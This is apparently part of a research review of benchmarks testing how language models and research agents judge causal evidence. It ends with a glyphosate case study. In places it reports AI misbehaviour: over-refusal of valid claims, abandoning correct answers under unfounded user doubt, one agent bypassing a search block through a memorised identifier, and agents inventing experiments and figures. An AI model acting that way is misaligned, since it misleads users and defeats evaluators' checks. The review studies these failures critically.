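Haiku would look safe on a test containing only traps, but it also rejected most of the good evidence. It rejected the claim that striking a match caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen and the chemistry of the match head were also necessary. Almost nothing would count as a cause if a cause had to be enough on its own. Smoking, for example, would not count as a cause of lung cancer, because many smokers never get it.

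These percentages are rough estimates. Haiku accepted 20 of 50 valid claims, so the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 0.07, and the 95% interval is roughly 26% to 54%. Sonnet's interval is 46% to 74%. If the two models' answers are treated as independent, the interval for the 20-point gap between them is about 1 to 39 points. GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score has an interval of 93% to 100%, so it clearly accepted more valid claims than Haiku or Sonnet. Chang's own breakdown of CausalT3 lists only 50 cases at this level, counting both valid and invalid claims, so the true intervals may be wider.

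Geng and colleagues classify these cases as association, but the claim about the match concerns the cause of a single event, which makes it counterfactual in Pearl's hierarchy. The subset seems to measure a model's willingness to accept obvious causes more than its understanding of association.

### Associations mistaken for effects

Geng and colleagues measured rung collapse on 1,360 questions about interventions. In each question, an association seems to support the causal claim, but the correct answer is no.

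| Model | Invalid claims accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that more capable models show rung collapse less often, but still show it. However, a program that answered "no" 1,360 times would have a collapse rate of 0%, so a low rate could come from better reasoning or from reluctance to say yes. GPT-5.2 accepted 90% of valid claims in the smaller test, so reluctance probably doesn't explain its result. It might explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, because if Chang's label is right, that model had the least rung collapse but also rejected 40% of valid claims.

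The differences at the bottom of the table are also small compared with the uncertainty about the right answers. Agreement on those answers reached 94% in the final phase of validation, so two models that score 96.3% and 98.5% could differ mainly on cases where people would dispute the answer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on another set of intervention questions from the same benchmark. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) used 1,000 cases, each containing a trap. Before anyone criticised its answers, the model scored 33.2%, the lowest of five models, compared with 98.5% on the rung-collapse questions. The cases, prompts and scoring may all have differed, but neither paper explains the gap. Neither number is a reliable measure of the model's general ability to reason about interventions.

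### Right answers abandoned under pressure

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. Chang tested two kinds of pressure using 304 cases about interventions. In the first, the user called the conclusion obvious and said colleagues agreed. This had almost no effect on most models.

In the second, the model first judged whether the reasoning was valid or flawed. Whatever it answered, the user then replied, "I suspect your answer may not be accurate", and asked it to think again. The table uses the labels of Geng and colleagues, who report the same results. Chang again lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet where they list Sonnet 4.5.

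| Model | Right at first | Right at the end | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |

Sonnet's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3% because it changed 221 of its roughly 294 right answers. It also corrected all 10 of its wrong answers, but this is weak evidence that it recognized its mistakes. It changed most of its answers, and with only two possible answers, any change to a wrong one makes it right. GPT-5.2 was more selective, changing about 65% of its wrong answers and 13% of its right ones.

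The user's doubt gave the models no new evidence. A model that is right 96.7% of the time should change its answer only if the user is about 29 times as likely to express doubt after a wrong answer as after a right one. In the test, the user expressed doubt after every answer. The models had no access to that information, but doubt expressed without a reason is rarely such strong evidence.

A research agent should still change its answer when someone points out a real error. A fair test would therefore include both sound and unfounded objections, just as a test of refusal needs both valid and invalid claims. A model that never changed an answer would score perfectly on Chang's measure of abandoned answers, but it would also ignore valid corrections.

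Chang and Geng tested criticism that had some content. A second model, the auditor, checked whether the first model's reasoning supported its answer, without knowing the right answer. The researchers varied only the tone of the criticism. Five models answered 226 cases each. They gave up 100 of their 518 right answers after polite criticism and 149 after stern criticism. They corrected 154 of their 612 wrong answers after polite criticism and 188 after stern criticism, so the sterner tone made the models correct 34 more wrong answers but give up 49 more right ones.

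Models gave up 30.1% of their right answers on causal questions, but only 2.1% in arithmetic. One likely reason is that a model can redo a sum but often has no equally simple way to settle a dispute over confounding.

The choice of judge also changed which model appeared to abandon more of its right answers. With GPT-4o judging, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to abandon 17.1% and Llama 3.3 70B 23.4%. With GPT-5.2 judging the same answers, the figures were 33.3% for Claude and 12.7% for Llama.

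### Flaws named but not acted on

GPT-4o's answer about chocolate and Nobel prizes is an example of what Geng and colleagues call *dissonance*, where a model names the flaw in a claim but does not adjust its verdict to match. They report that on the 1,000-case set, five models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but did so without adjusting their verdicts in 48% to 55% of all cases. If this is right, scoring a model only on whether it mentions confounding would greatly overstate how often it refuses correctly.

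The figures come from the RAudit experiments, but Chang and Geng define dissonance differently, as the share of *detected* errors that stayed uncorrected rather than the share of all cases. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw in 91.2% of cases and had a dissonance rate of 49.5%. If that rate is a share of all cases, the model both named the flaw and acted on it in 41.7% of cases. If it is a share of detected errors, the result is 0.912 × 0.505, or about 46%. For GPT-4o the difference is larger, 35% against 43%.

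The models had help finding these flaws. Before answering again, they received the auditor's judgment of which trap they had fallen into and had to draw a causal diagram. A model that then wrote "this is a confounder error" may only have been repeating that judgment.

The auditor was also often wrong about the trap. It was right 86% of the time when it named confounding, but only 33% for selection bias and 14.5% for feedback loops. A model that kept its verdict after a mistaken criticism may have had good reason to. The experiment is decent evidence that models can repeat a diagnosis without using it, but poor evidence of how often they spot a flaw themselves and then ignore it.

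### Whether the answer key is right

A refusal test depends on correctly identifying which claims should be refused. CausalT5k counts "mechanism plus dose" as a valid design, which many epidemiologists would dispute. For example, the association between coffee and pancreatic cancer grew stronger with dose, and a researcher could easily have suggested a biological pathway, but smoking explained the association. An agent that asked about smoking would have been right to do so, but it could lose marks for over-refusal under this design, depending on how carefully the test scenario ruled out confounders.

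GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped check the cases and later took some of the tests. In the expansion phase, a new case went to human reviewers only if two language models agreed on its answer and structure. This probably removed some badly written cases, but it may also have removed hard ones that the models got wrong. Both effects would raise the scores of the models that checked the cases, and of other models that make similar mistakes.

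The key also seems to apply different standards to similar stories. One case claims that the German government's printing of money to cover its deficits caused the hyperinflation of the early 1920s. Geng and colleagues mark this claim as invalid because the story doesn't compare what happened with what another policy would have done. But they mark the claim about the match as valid, even though that story has no comparison with an unstruck match. All six models endorsed the hyperinflation claim, then changed their answers once someone named the supposed trap. They could just as easily have been deferring to that person as recognizing a flaw in the claim.

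Of the 42 cases that at least four of the six models got wrong, 33 were about history. Models may accept familiar historical explanations too readily, or the answer key may be based on an unusually strict standard for history.

The counterfactual cases have a similar problem. In one, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. The key's answer is that the machine would not have beeped if he hadn't pressed it. In another, which Chang gives as an example, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. The key's answer is "conditional", because the story doesn't say whether the button is the only cause. Nothing in the two stories seems to justify the different answers.

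Chang reports that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" on 92% of counterfactuals and calls this paralysis. When asked about Bob, the model answered that the machine might have another trigger, which is almost exactly the reasoning the answer key requires for Alice. GPT-5.2 may well hedge too much, but these examples don't establish that.

Some of the hard cases are fair. In one, a character argues that regression to the mean could explain the results of a training programme, and the claim to judge is that this settles whether the programme worked. All six models agreed with the character. The answer in the key is no, because only a control group could show whether regression to the mean did explain the results. Fisher's gene for smoking was also a possible explanation that nobody had tested.

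A specification needs to cover the choice between "reduces", "probably reduces" and "may reduce". Even with a perfect answer key, the association and intervention cases cannot test this choice because they allow only yes or no. A model could pass every case and still write "reduces" when the evidence is of low certainty.

### Traps in data and causes that are not there

Test questions written as stories give a model most of the information it needs. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on simulated data instead. Its benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 15 kinds of challenge, each with five datasets and five versions of the question. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

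The best of the ten models, o4-mini, scored 40.7% overall when it answered directly and 43.0% when it wrote code to analyse the data. With fewer hints, its direct score fell from 60.7% on the easiest questions to 17.8% on the hardest, and its score with code fell from 56.7% to 32.8%. The hardest version is the most realistic, because researchers seldom know in advance which trap their data contain. Part of the drop may come from the wording, however, because the easier questions also list what the answer should report. The models tested are also old.

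Du and colleagues also tested whether a name could override the data. They invented a drink, called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", and supplied data showing either a benefit or a harm. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four combinations, so its answer depended on neither the name nor the data. All three models were right in two of the four cases, but Claude would have had a perfect score on a test that used only beneficial drinks.

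GPT-4o graded the answers in this benchmark. On 150 of them, its marks differed from those of human graders by an average of 11% of the maximum score. That is close enough to reveal large failures, but not to reliably rank models with similar scores.

*CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with questions based on an American health survey. Nine models each answered 60 main questions and 20 negative controls (scenarios with no causal relationship). All nine claimed a cause in at least one control. Gao and colleagues conclude that current models lack genuine causal reasoning.

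The result is much weaker than that. A model that wrongly found a cause in 10% of such scenarios would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of failing at least one of 20. If their errors were independent, nine such models would have about a 31% chance of all failing at least one. The finding rules out near-perfect models but is consistent with anything from occasional to constant errors. The number of controls each model failed would be far more informative.

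Negative controls also reward a different answer from informed refusal. In CausalNHANES, the correct answer to a negative control is that no causal relationship exists. For the supplement study with only four counts, that answer would be another overclaim, because the supplement might work. An agent needs to know when to say "there is no effect" and when to say "this evidence cannot show whether there is one".

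### Errors that enter partway through

A research agent rarely has to judge a causal claim as a single question. It may adopt a bad assumption early in a project and build on it. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, tested this by turning 620 science problems into tasks of 3 to 13 connected steps. They ran eight models on each task twice, once as written and once with a disturbance. One of the 13 kinds of disturbance treats a correlation as a cause. Another adds unsupported pressure from an authority to reach a particular conclusion.

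Disturbances to the reasoning, which include the causal mistake, reduced success the most on average. Disturbances to the conclusion, which include pressure from authority, most reduced the accuracy of the information and the validity of the reasoning. Models that did better on the undisturbed tasks could also lose more when the tasks were disturbed, partly because a model that solves most problems has more successes to lose.

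Errors often took several steps to cause visible damage. Once an error had spread beyond the step where it first appeared, it was much more likely to persist than to be corrected, and the models often continued the task without noticing it. In the supplement study, for example, an agent could note early on that "the supplement lowers risk", then use that claim to calculate a dose and estimate a cost. It might finally refuse to recommend the supplement because of the cost, without ever having questioned whether it works.

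## How research agents use evidence in practice

A model can find the flaw in every test story about confounding and still ignore the data when it does research. A research agent can often give the expected answer from what it learned in training, without opening the files it was given to analyse. To find out what an agent relied on, researchers have to change the data and see whether the answer changes.

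### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Kate Zhang and Yuante Li used questions from BAISBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis, in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* The benchmark's data record how active each gene is in individual cells, and its multiple-choice questions come from the conclusions of published studies. Only 22 of the 193 questions could be settled with a single statistic computed from the supplied files. Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the data did not support the official answer, leaving 18.

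They made three new versions of the data for each question:

- One preserves the evidence. The cells and genes are in a different order and have new labels, but the right answer is the same.
- One withdraws the evidence, for example by deleting a gene or a group of patients, so the data no longer settle the question.
- One reverses the evidence, for example by swapping the values of two genes, so the data support a different answer.

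Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic for each question in advance and recomputed it on every altered file to confirm that the edit had worked. An agent had discovered an early swap from a file name left in a compressed file's header, so they had one program rewrite all the files, including the originals. Every run used the same prompt and started in a fresh workspace without internet access.

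One question was which gene marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, and the reference statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. Five models answered three times each, and a biomedical agent called Biomni answered once. All 16 runs gave PECAM1 on the original data. All 16 still gave it after Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the files, though in three runs the agent also said the data could not settle the question. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing and still chose it as "the only option left". When Zhang and Li instead swapped the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, five runs switched to PAX7 and 11 kept PECAM1.

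*Evidence-grounded accuracy* counts a correct answer only if the agent also passes two tests:

- With the evidence withdrawn, it changes its answer or states that the data cannot settle the question.
- With the evidence reversed, it gives the answer that the new data support.

On the tendon question, ordinary accuracy is 16 out of 16 and evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16. The table gives the results for all 18 questions.

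| Model | Correct with the data | Correct without the data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy and 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. When the evidence was missing, they said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. Random variation explains little of this, because the models repeated their original answer 98% of the time both when the evidence was preserved and when they reran the original data.

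Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from switching to another answer when the evidence was missing, without mentioning the problem. If agents are scored as correct only when they state that the data cannot settle the question, every agent's score falls to between 17% and 28%.

### Why ordinary accuracy misses the problem

Suppose two agents run the same code on the original tendon data and both answer PECAM1. One would switch to PAX7 if the data supported it instead, while the other would answer PECAM1 whatever the data showed. Their runs on the original data are identical, so any score based only on those runs will be the same for both. Reading their explanations doesn't help, because those can be identical too. Whether the data determined the answer is a causal question, and Zhang and Li could answer it because they could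 change the data and run the agent again.

Some benchmarks compare an agent's accuracy with and without the data, which measures only the average effect of having it. The Claude models were right 83% of the time without any files, and having the files added 12 percentage points, but the comparison doesn't identify which correct answers depended on them. An agent can also know the answer beforehand and still check it properly, so evidence-grounded accuracy can be much higher than 12%.

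Ordinary scoring can penalise the use of evidence. When the data are reversed, the benchmark's official answer stays the same, so an agent that follows the new data gets no credit. In only about 12% of comparisons, an AI judge that had the official answer and a record of the agent's work scored a run that followed the reversed data above one that didn't. The figure rose to 82% when Zhang and Li told the judge that matching the official answer was not enough.

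### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it can't analyse the data or because its prior knowledge overrides the data. To test which, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions, and in their data, with meaningless labels such as G21386. When the Claude models didn't have the data, this lowered their accuracy from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. When they had the data, their accuracy barely changed, from 94% to 91%, so they could do the analysis. With the names replaced, the models followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

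Hiding the names helped less when the evidence was missing. The agents checked the three remaining genes, ruled them out, and chose the fourth by elimination. That is sensible in a multiple-choice exam, but a researcher rarely knows that one of four answers is right. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude models chose it in 57% of runs with missing evidence and never with the original data. A specification that gives agents wording for insufficient evidence could therefore prevent some overclaims with little downside.

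Reversed evidence is harder to judge. A biologist who found PAX7 marking blood vessel cells would suspect a labelling error, and would be right. In another question, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene typical of rod cells in the eye, to cone cells. Sonnet concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. This fairly described what had happened to the data, but evidence-grounded accuracy counts it as a failure, so 41% probably understates how often the agents behaved reasonably. However, most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict with the data. The agent could have written that PECAM1 is the standard blood vessel marker but that these data point to PAX7. A reader would then know that the answer came from background knowledge and that someone should check the files.

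The agents had less prior knowledge to recall in four problems with simulated genetic data. Their answers tracked changes in the data about as often as repeated runs agreed with one another, but most were inaccurate. In one problem, the true difference between two groups was 2.40, and Opus estimated 1.87. When Zhang and Li swapped the groups, its estimate became −1.87. Its answers depended entirely on the data but got no credit because both were too far from the true values.

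With only 18 questions, the figures for single models are rough. The 95% interval for how often Opus followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. Most of the questions ask which gene or type of cell stands out, and none asks for a causal conclusion. But if an agent's answer about an association doesn't depend on the data, the agent has no basis for a causal claim from the same data. One question asked which gene becomes more active in deep tooth decay. After Zhang and Li removed all the cells of deeply decayed teeth from the dataset, Opus, GPT-5.6 Sol and Biomni each noticed that the cells were missing but still named the expected gene, even though the remaining data couldn't support that answer.

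### Too certain and too cautious

An agent that does use the data still has to judge how much they support. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tables from a large study of Alzheimer's disease and 36 claims based on published papers. The agents had to choose the participants, measurements and methods themselves, then call each claim supported, contradicted or undetermined. Experts had set the right answers after running their own analyses. Each agent made 108 judgments, three per claim.

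In every run, the agent's code reproduced its reported numbers. But both agents disagreed with the experts in 29 judgments, all about whether the evidence was strong enough for a definite conclusion.

| Model | Matched the experts | Overly certain | Overly cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 7 | 22 |

One claim was that, "in these data", people with normal cognition who test positive for both amyloid and tau progress to dementia faster than people who test negative for both. Amyloid and tau are proteins that build up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Six of the 36 people positive for both developed dementia (16.7%), compared with 2 of the 342 people negative for both (0.6%). The experts judged the claim supported. Claude gave the same answer in all three runs, while GPT-6 Astra answered "undetermined" in all three because so few people had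 developed dementia.

There were only eight cases, but they were divided very unevenly. If the test results were unrelated to dementia, the positive group would have had 8 × 36 / 378, or about 0.8 cases, on average. The probability that six or more of the eight would fall in that group by chance is about 1 in 80,000, ignoring differences in how long researchers followed each person. In one run, GPT-6 Astra estimated that positive people developed dementia at 45 times the rate of negative people, with a 95% interval from 9 to 230. The size of the difference was very uncertain, but the claim was only about its direction, and the whole interval was above 1.

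Claude's verdict was therefore right, but it supports only an association, since age, for example, could make both positive tests and dementia more likely.

The models also disagreed on whether people whose tau builds up faster decline faster. The experts answered "undetermined". When they redrew the participants at random 2,000 times, only 68% of the repeats supported the claim. Claude called it supported in all three runs. In one run, its own interval for the association included zero (−0.009 to 0.367), but it gave more weight to its alternative analyses, 94% of which were statistically significant. Those analyses reused the same people, so chance differences in who took part could have affected them all. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "undetermined" each time.

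Claude and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors, so a specification needs separate limits on each kind. The data are too limited to conclude that Claude is overconfident and GPT-6 Astra too cautious in general. Claude's 18 overly certain judgments could come from as few as six claims, each misjudged three times, and all the data came from one group of participants.

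Access to the data raised Claude's accuracy from 59% to 73% and GPT-6 Astra's from 41% to 73%. But on claims about how tau builds up, Claude's accuracy fell from 75% to 67%, while GPT-6 Astra's rose from 33% to 86%.

### Drawing conclusions from the literature

Agents also have to weigh other people's studies. Jung, Diniz and colleagues built the SciConBench benchmark from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews (*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, 2026). An agent receives a review's question, searches the web for evidence and writes a paragraph of conclusions. Software blocks the review and any search results published after it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got round the block by using a memorised identifier to fetch a review from a database, and Jung and colleagues had to block that route too.

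To score a conclusion, models split it into single facts and compared these with the review. Suppose an agent writes ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three. Its *precision* is the share supported times the share not contradicted, or 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it covers half of the facts in the reviewers' own conclusion, its *recall* is 0.5. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.52.

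None of the eight systems in the main test did this task well. The best, o3-deep-research, scored 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol later reached 0.411, compared with 0.95 for the reviewers' own conclusions. True facts that the review omits also lower the score, so a low score doesn't mean that most of a conclusion is false. But between 45% and 84% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, depending on the system and whether the block was on. Some of these contradictions are open to dispute, because two doctors who did the same classification agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52).

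Jung and colleagues read 20 records of agents at work and found failures in combining the evidence in 18 of them and errors in searching for or choosing sources in six. In some cases the agent overstated the certainty of evidence that was "very uncertain". Under GRADE, even "may reduce" is too strong for such evidence. In other cases the agent gave effect sizes that appeared in none of its sources.

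An earlier benchmark, MedEvidence, gave models the studies they needed, so they didn't have to search. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions about the reviewers' conclusions in 100 Cochrane reviews. The possible answers were that an outcome was higher, lower or no different, that the effect was uncertain, or that there were insufficient data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, was right 62.4% of the time, though newer models have since replaced all 24. The models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", and a prompt telling them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not make them noticeably more sceptical.

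DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't discount weak studies. But the comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also classified what each study showed. The models also had only abstracts for about two-thirds of the studies, and an abstract rarely reveals a flaw such as staff being able to see which group the next patient would join.

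The answer key treats a review's statement that there was "no significant difference" as "no difference", which is the mistake that GRADE's wording rules are meant to prevent. A model that correctly followed those rules could therefore lose marks.

### How people and models word the same findings

Human researchers often use causal wording for observational findings, so matching them would be a low standard for agents. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used software to classify 194,631 articles and found that 46% of cross-sectional social science papers use causal wording. The Computational Social Science Lab reports that the share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the rate was higher in more prestigious journals (54%) than in less prestigious ones (43%). Causal wording is also common in health research.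 In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022), reviewers rated articles from 18 leading journals and judged that only 13.8% of the wording linking an exposure to an outcome had no causal implication.

The 46% is the share of articles with at least one causal phrase. When the Pennsylvania team matched individual claims in the abstracts and full texts of 100 articles, it classified 26.8% of the claims as causal overreach.

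The team also asked GPT-4.1 and American adults with college degrees to summarise 28 such abstracts with causal wording, either unchanged or in one of three altered versions. The table shows how many of the summaries made a causal claim, according to Silicon Canals' report.

| Version of the abstract | People's summaries | GPT-4.1's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original with a note that the study could not establish causation | 64.2% | 41.7% |
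| Original with the note and AI feedback on its wording | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten without causal wording | 49.6% | 89.8% |

People responded most to the wording of the abstract, while GPT-4.1 responded most to the explicit warnings. When the abstract contained no causal wording, the model still added some in nine out of ten summaries. An agent's text may reach human readers directly or through another model's summary, which is another reason to require a label for the study's design as well as the right verb. Neither the label nor the verb is certain to change what people believe, since none of the altered versions significantly changed participants' answers about whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome.

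A further test covered five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When prompted for plain language or for the research's real-world significance, every model made more unhedged causal claims than the abstracts did. Prompting for caution lowered the average to 5%. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (2026) likewise reports that AI summaries can overstate causation less often than the original abstracts.

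An instruction to be cautious is easy to add to an agent's prompt, but this test doesn't show that the models became better at judging evidence, because the team chose the articles for their weak designs. As with benchmarks of refusal, the test should also include studies that do support a causal claim. The Computational Social Science Lab adds that models can describe the same paper differently depending on the user's attitudes, so testing a prompt with a single neutral user may not be enough.

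### Claims that agents correct and experiments they invent

In the experiment described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents spent twelve weeks writing studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewing one another's work. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. A journal run by the agents flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. That figure isn't comparable with the 46% for human authors, because the journal counted every kind of overclaiming and its reviewers were not always reliable.

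In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly revised their claims before publication. Another agent withdrew a paper after discovering that its test had leaked the answers. Without the leak, the paper's reported accuracy of 91.7% fell to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

Checks worked much better when they involved running code. Reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. They could hardly tell the two apart, so an author would have gained little by disclosing the limitation. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, so an agent that gave up its claim after every major criticism would have been wrong about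 half the time.

In a blinded comparison, two Gemini models rated the agents' papers about two points out of ten higher than human papers for how well their claims matched their evidence. The ratings are hard to trust because the judges read only the text. Maier reports that all 21 text-only judges in a separate check failed a simple test that used scrambled text. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

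Research agents sometimes report evidence that doesn't exist, which is a different problem from overclaiming. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories examined 135 papers by nine agents and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Some papers described experiments that never took place, and others contained figures that differed from the experimental logs. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity review, as did 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's, but six of the nine agents had no papers that passed.

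Rules about wording can't detect invented evidence, so the specification has to define evidence as what the logs and data files contain, and someone other than the author has to check the paper against them. When the agents in the Carnegie Mellon study assessed their own work, reviewers found them too forgiving in 58 of 64 cases.

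## Where experts reach different verdicts from the same evidence

Having someone else check an agent's conclusions works best when qualified reviewers would agree, but often they don't. They may interpret the same study differently. In the five supplement trials, for example, staff could see which group the next volunteer would join, and two reviewers might disagree about whether that distorted the results. Reviewers can also agree about every study but weigh the kinds of evidence differently, so that one trusts four large cohorts more than one small trial. Or they may be answering different questions. One may be judging whether the supplement can prevent heart attacks at any dose, and another whether people should take the dose on sale.

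When two expert bodies seem to disagree, an agent should first identify where they differ, because answers to different questions may not conflict.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to be carcinogenic. Portier, Armstrong and colleagues defend IARC's verdict in *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, who work for EFSA and the German institute that prepared its assessment, defend EFSA's verdict in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017).

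The human evidence concerns non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Several case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease, linked it to glyphosate. A pooled American analysis of such studies had 650 cases, while the only cohort study had 92. The cohort study found a risk ratio of 1.1, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.9, which fits either no effect or a modest increase in risk. EFSA's experts gave the cohort study more weight, but Portier and colleagues trust the case-control studies more because the cohort's median follow-up of 6.7 years was probably too short for cancers to appear.

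IARC and EFSA disagreed less about the human studies than their headline verdicts suggest, and neither thought the studies had established a cause. IARC called the evidence "limited", meaning that a causal effect was credible but that chance, bias or confounding could also explain the association. EFSA called it "very limited".

They disagreed more sharply about mice. In one experiment, groups of 50 male mice received 0, 100, 300 or 1,000 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day. The numbers that developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, were 0, 0, 0 and 4. A *pairwise test* compares one dose with the untreated controls, while a *trend test* asks whether tumours increase with dose across all the groups. If glyphosate had no effect, the probability that all four tumours would fall in the top group is

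$$\frac{\binom{50}{4}}{\binom{100}{4}} \approx 0.059 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\binom{50}{4}}{\binom{200}{4}} \approx 0.0036$$

The first figure is based on only the top group and the controls, and the second on all 200 mice. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the same four tumours give a significant result on the trend test but not on the pairwise test. IARC counted the trend as evidence of cancer, while EFSA weighed the lack of a significant pairwise difference against it.

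*Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* reports that a workshop on the dispute traced it mainly to such readings of the animal evidence. The workshop criticised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for reasoning as EFSA did, because under the EPA's own guidelines a significant result on either test is enough to reject chance as the explanation. Requiring significance on both makes it easier to miss a real carcinogen.

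A better argument for EFSA's side is that experts who examine many tumour types in many studies will find some trends by chance. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The other mouse studies also did not clearly repeat the finding. One found no haemangiosarcomas among 49 males on nearly five times the dose, and another found two among 50 males on more than four times the dose.

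Tarazona and colleagues also discount kidney tumours that appeared mainly above 4,000 milligrams, more than four times the recommended maximum for such experiments. EFSA (2015) considered tumours at high doses unreliable because general toxicity could have caused them. Portier and colleagues answer that the mice showed no serious toxicity, while Tarazona and colleagues list damage to the liver, bladder and gut. Either way, this argument doesn't apply to the haemangiosarcomas at 1,000 milligrams, because the EU's own summary of that study records no harmful effects at that dose. EFSA assessed those tumours partly by how often untreated mice had developed them in earlier studies. Portier and colleagues object that much of that data came from a different strain or period.

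The evidence differed slightly, because EFSA used five industry studies that IARC had not considered. That can't fully explain the different verdicts, since some of the unpublished studies also contained significant trends. The two bodies also weighed laboratory evidence differently. IARC included published studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, and found strong evidence of DNA damage. EFSA gave priority to standardised tests of pure glyphosate in mammals, which were negative except at doses close to lethal.

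IARC and EFSA disagreed mostly because they read the animal studies differently, and partly because they weighed kinds of evidence differently. A popular explanation is that IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while regulators ask whether it does so at the doses people encounter. That doesn't fit this dispute, because EFSA's *Glyphosate* also gives a verdict on the hazard itself. It fits a 2016 United Nations panel much better, which could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice but concluded that residues in food were unlikely to cause cancer in people.

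More data have not ended the disagreement over glyphosate and lymphoma. In 2018 Andreotti and colleagues updated the cohort, which by then had 575 lymphoma cases, and found a risk ratio of 0.87 (0.64 to 1.20) for the heaviest users. The update largely resolves the complaint about few cases and short follow-up. But a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which included the update, still found 41% more lymphoma among the most exposed people. According to Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*, the European Chemicals Agency decided in 2022 not to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen and later kept to that decision after reviewing a new study.

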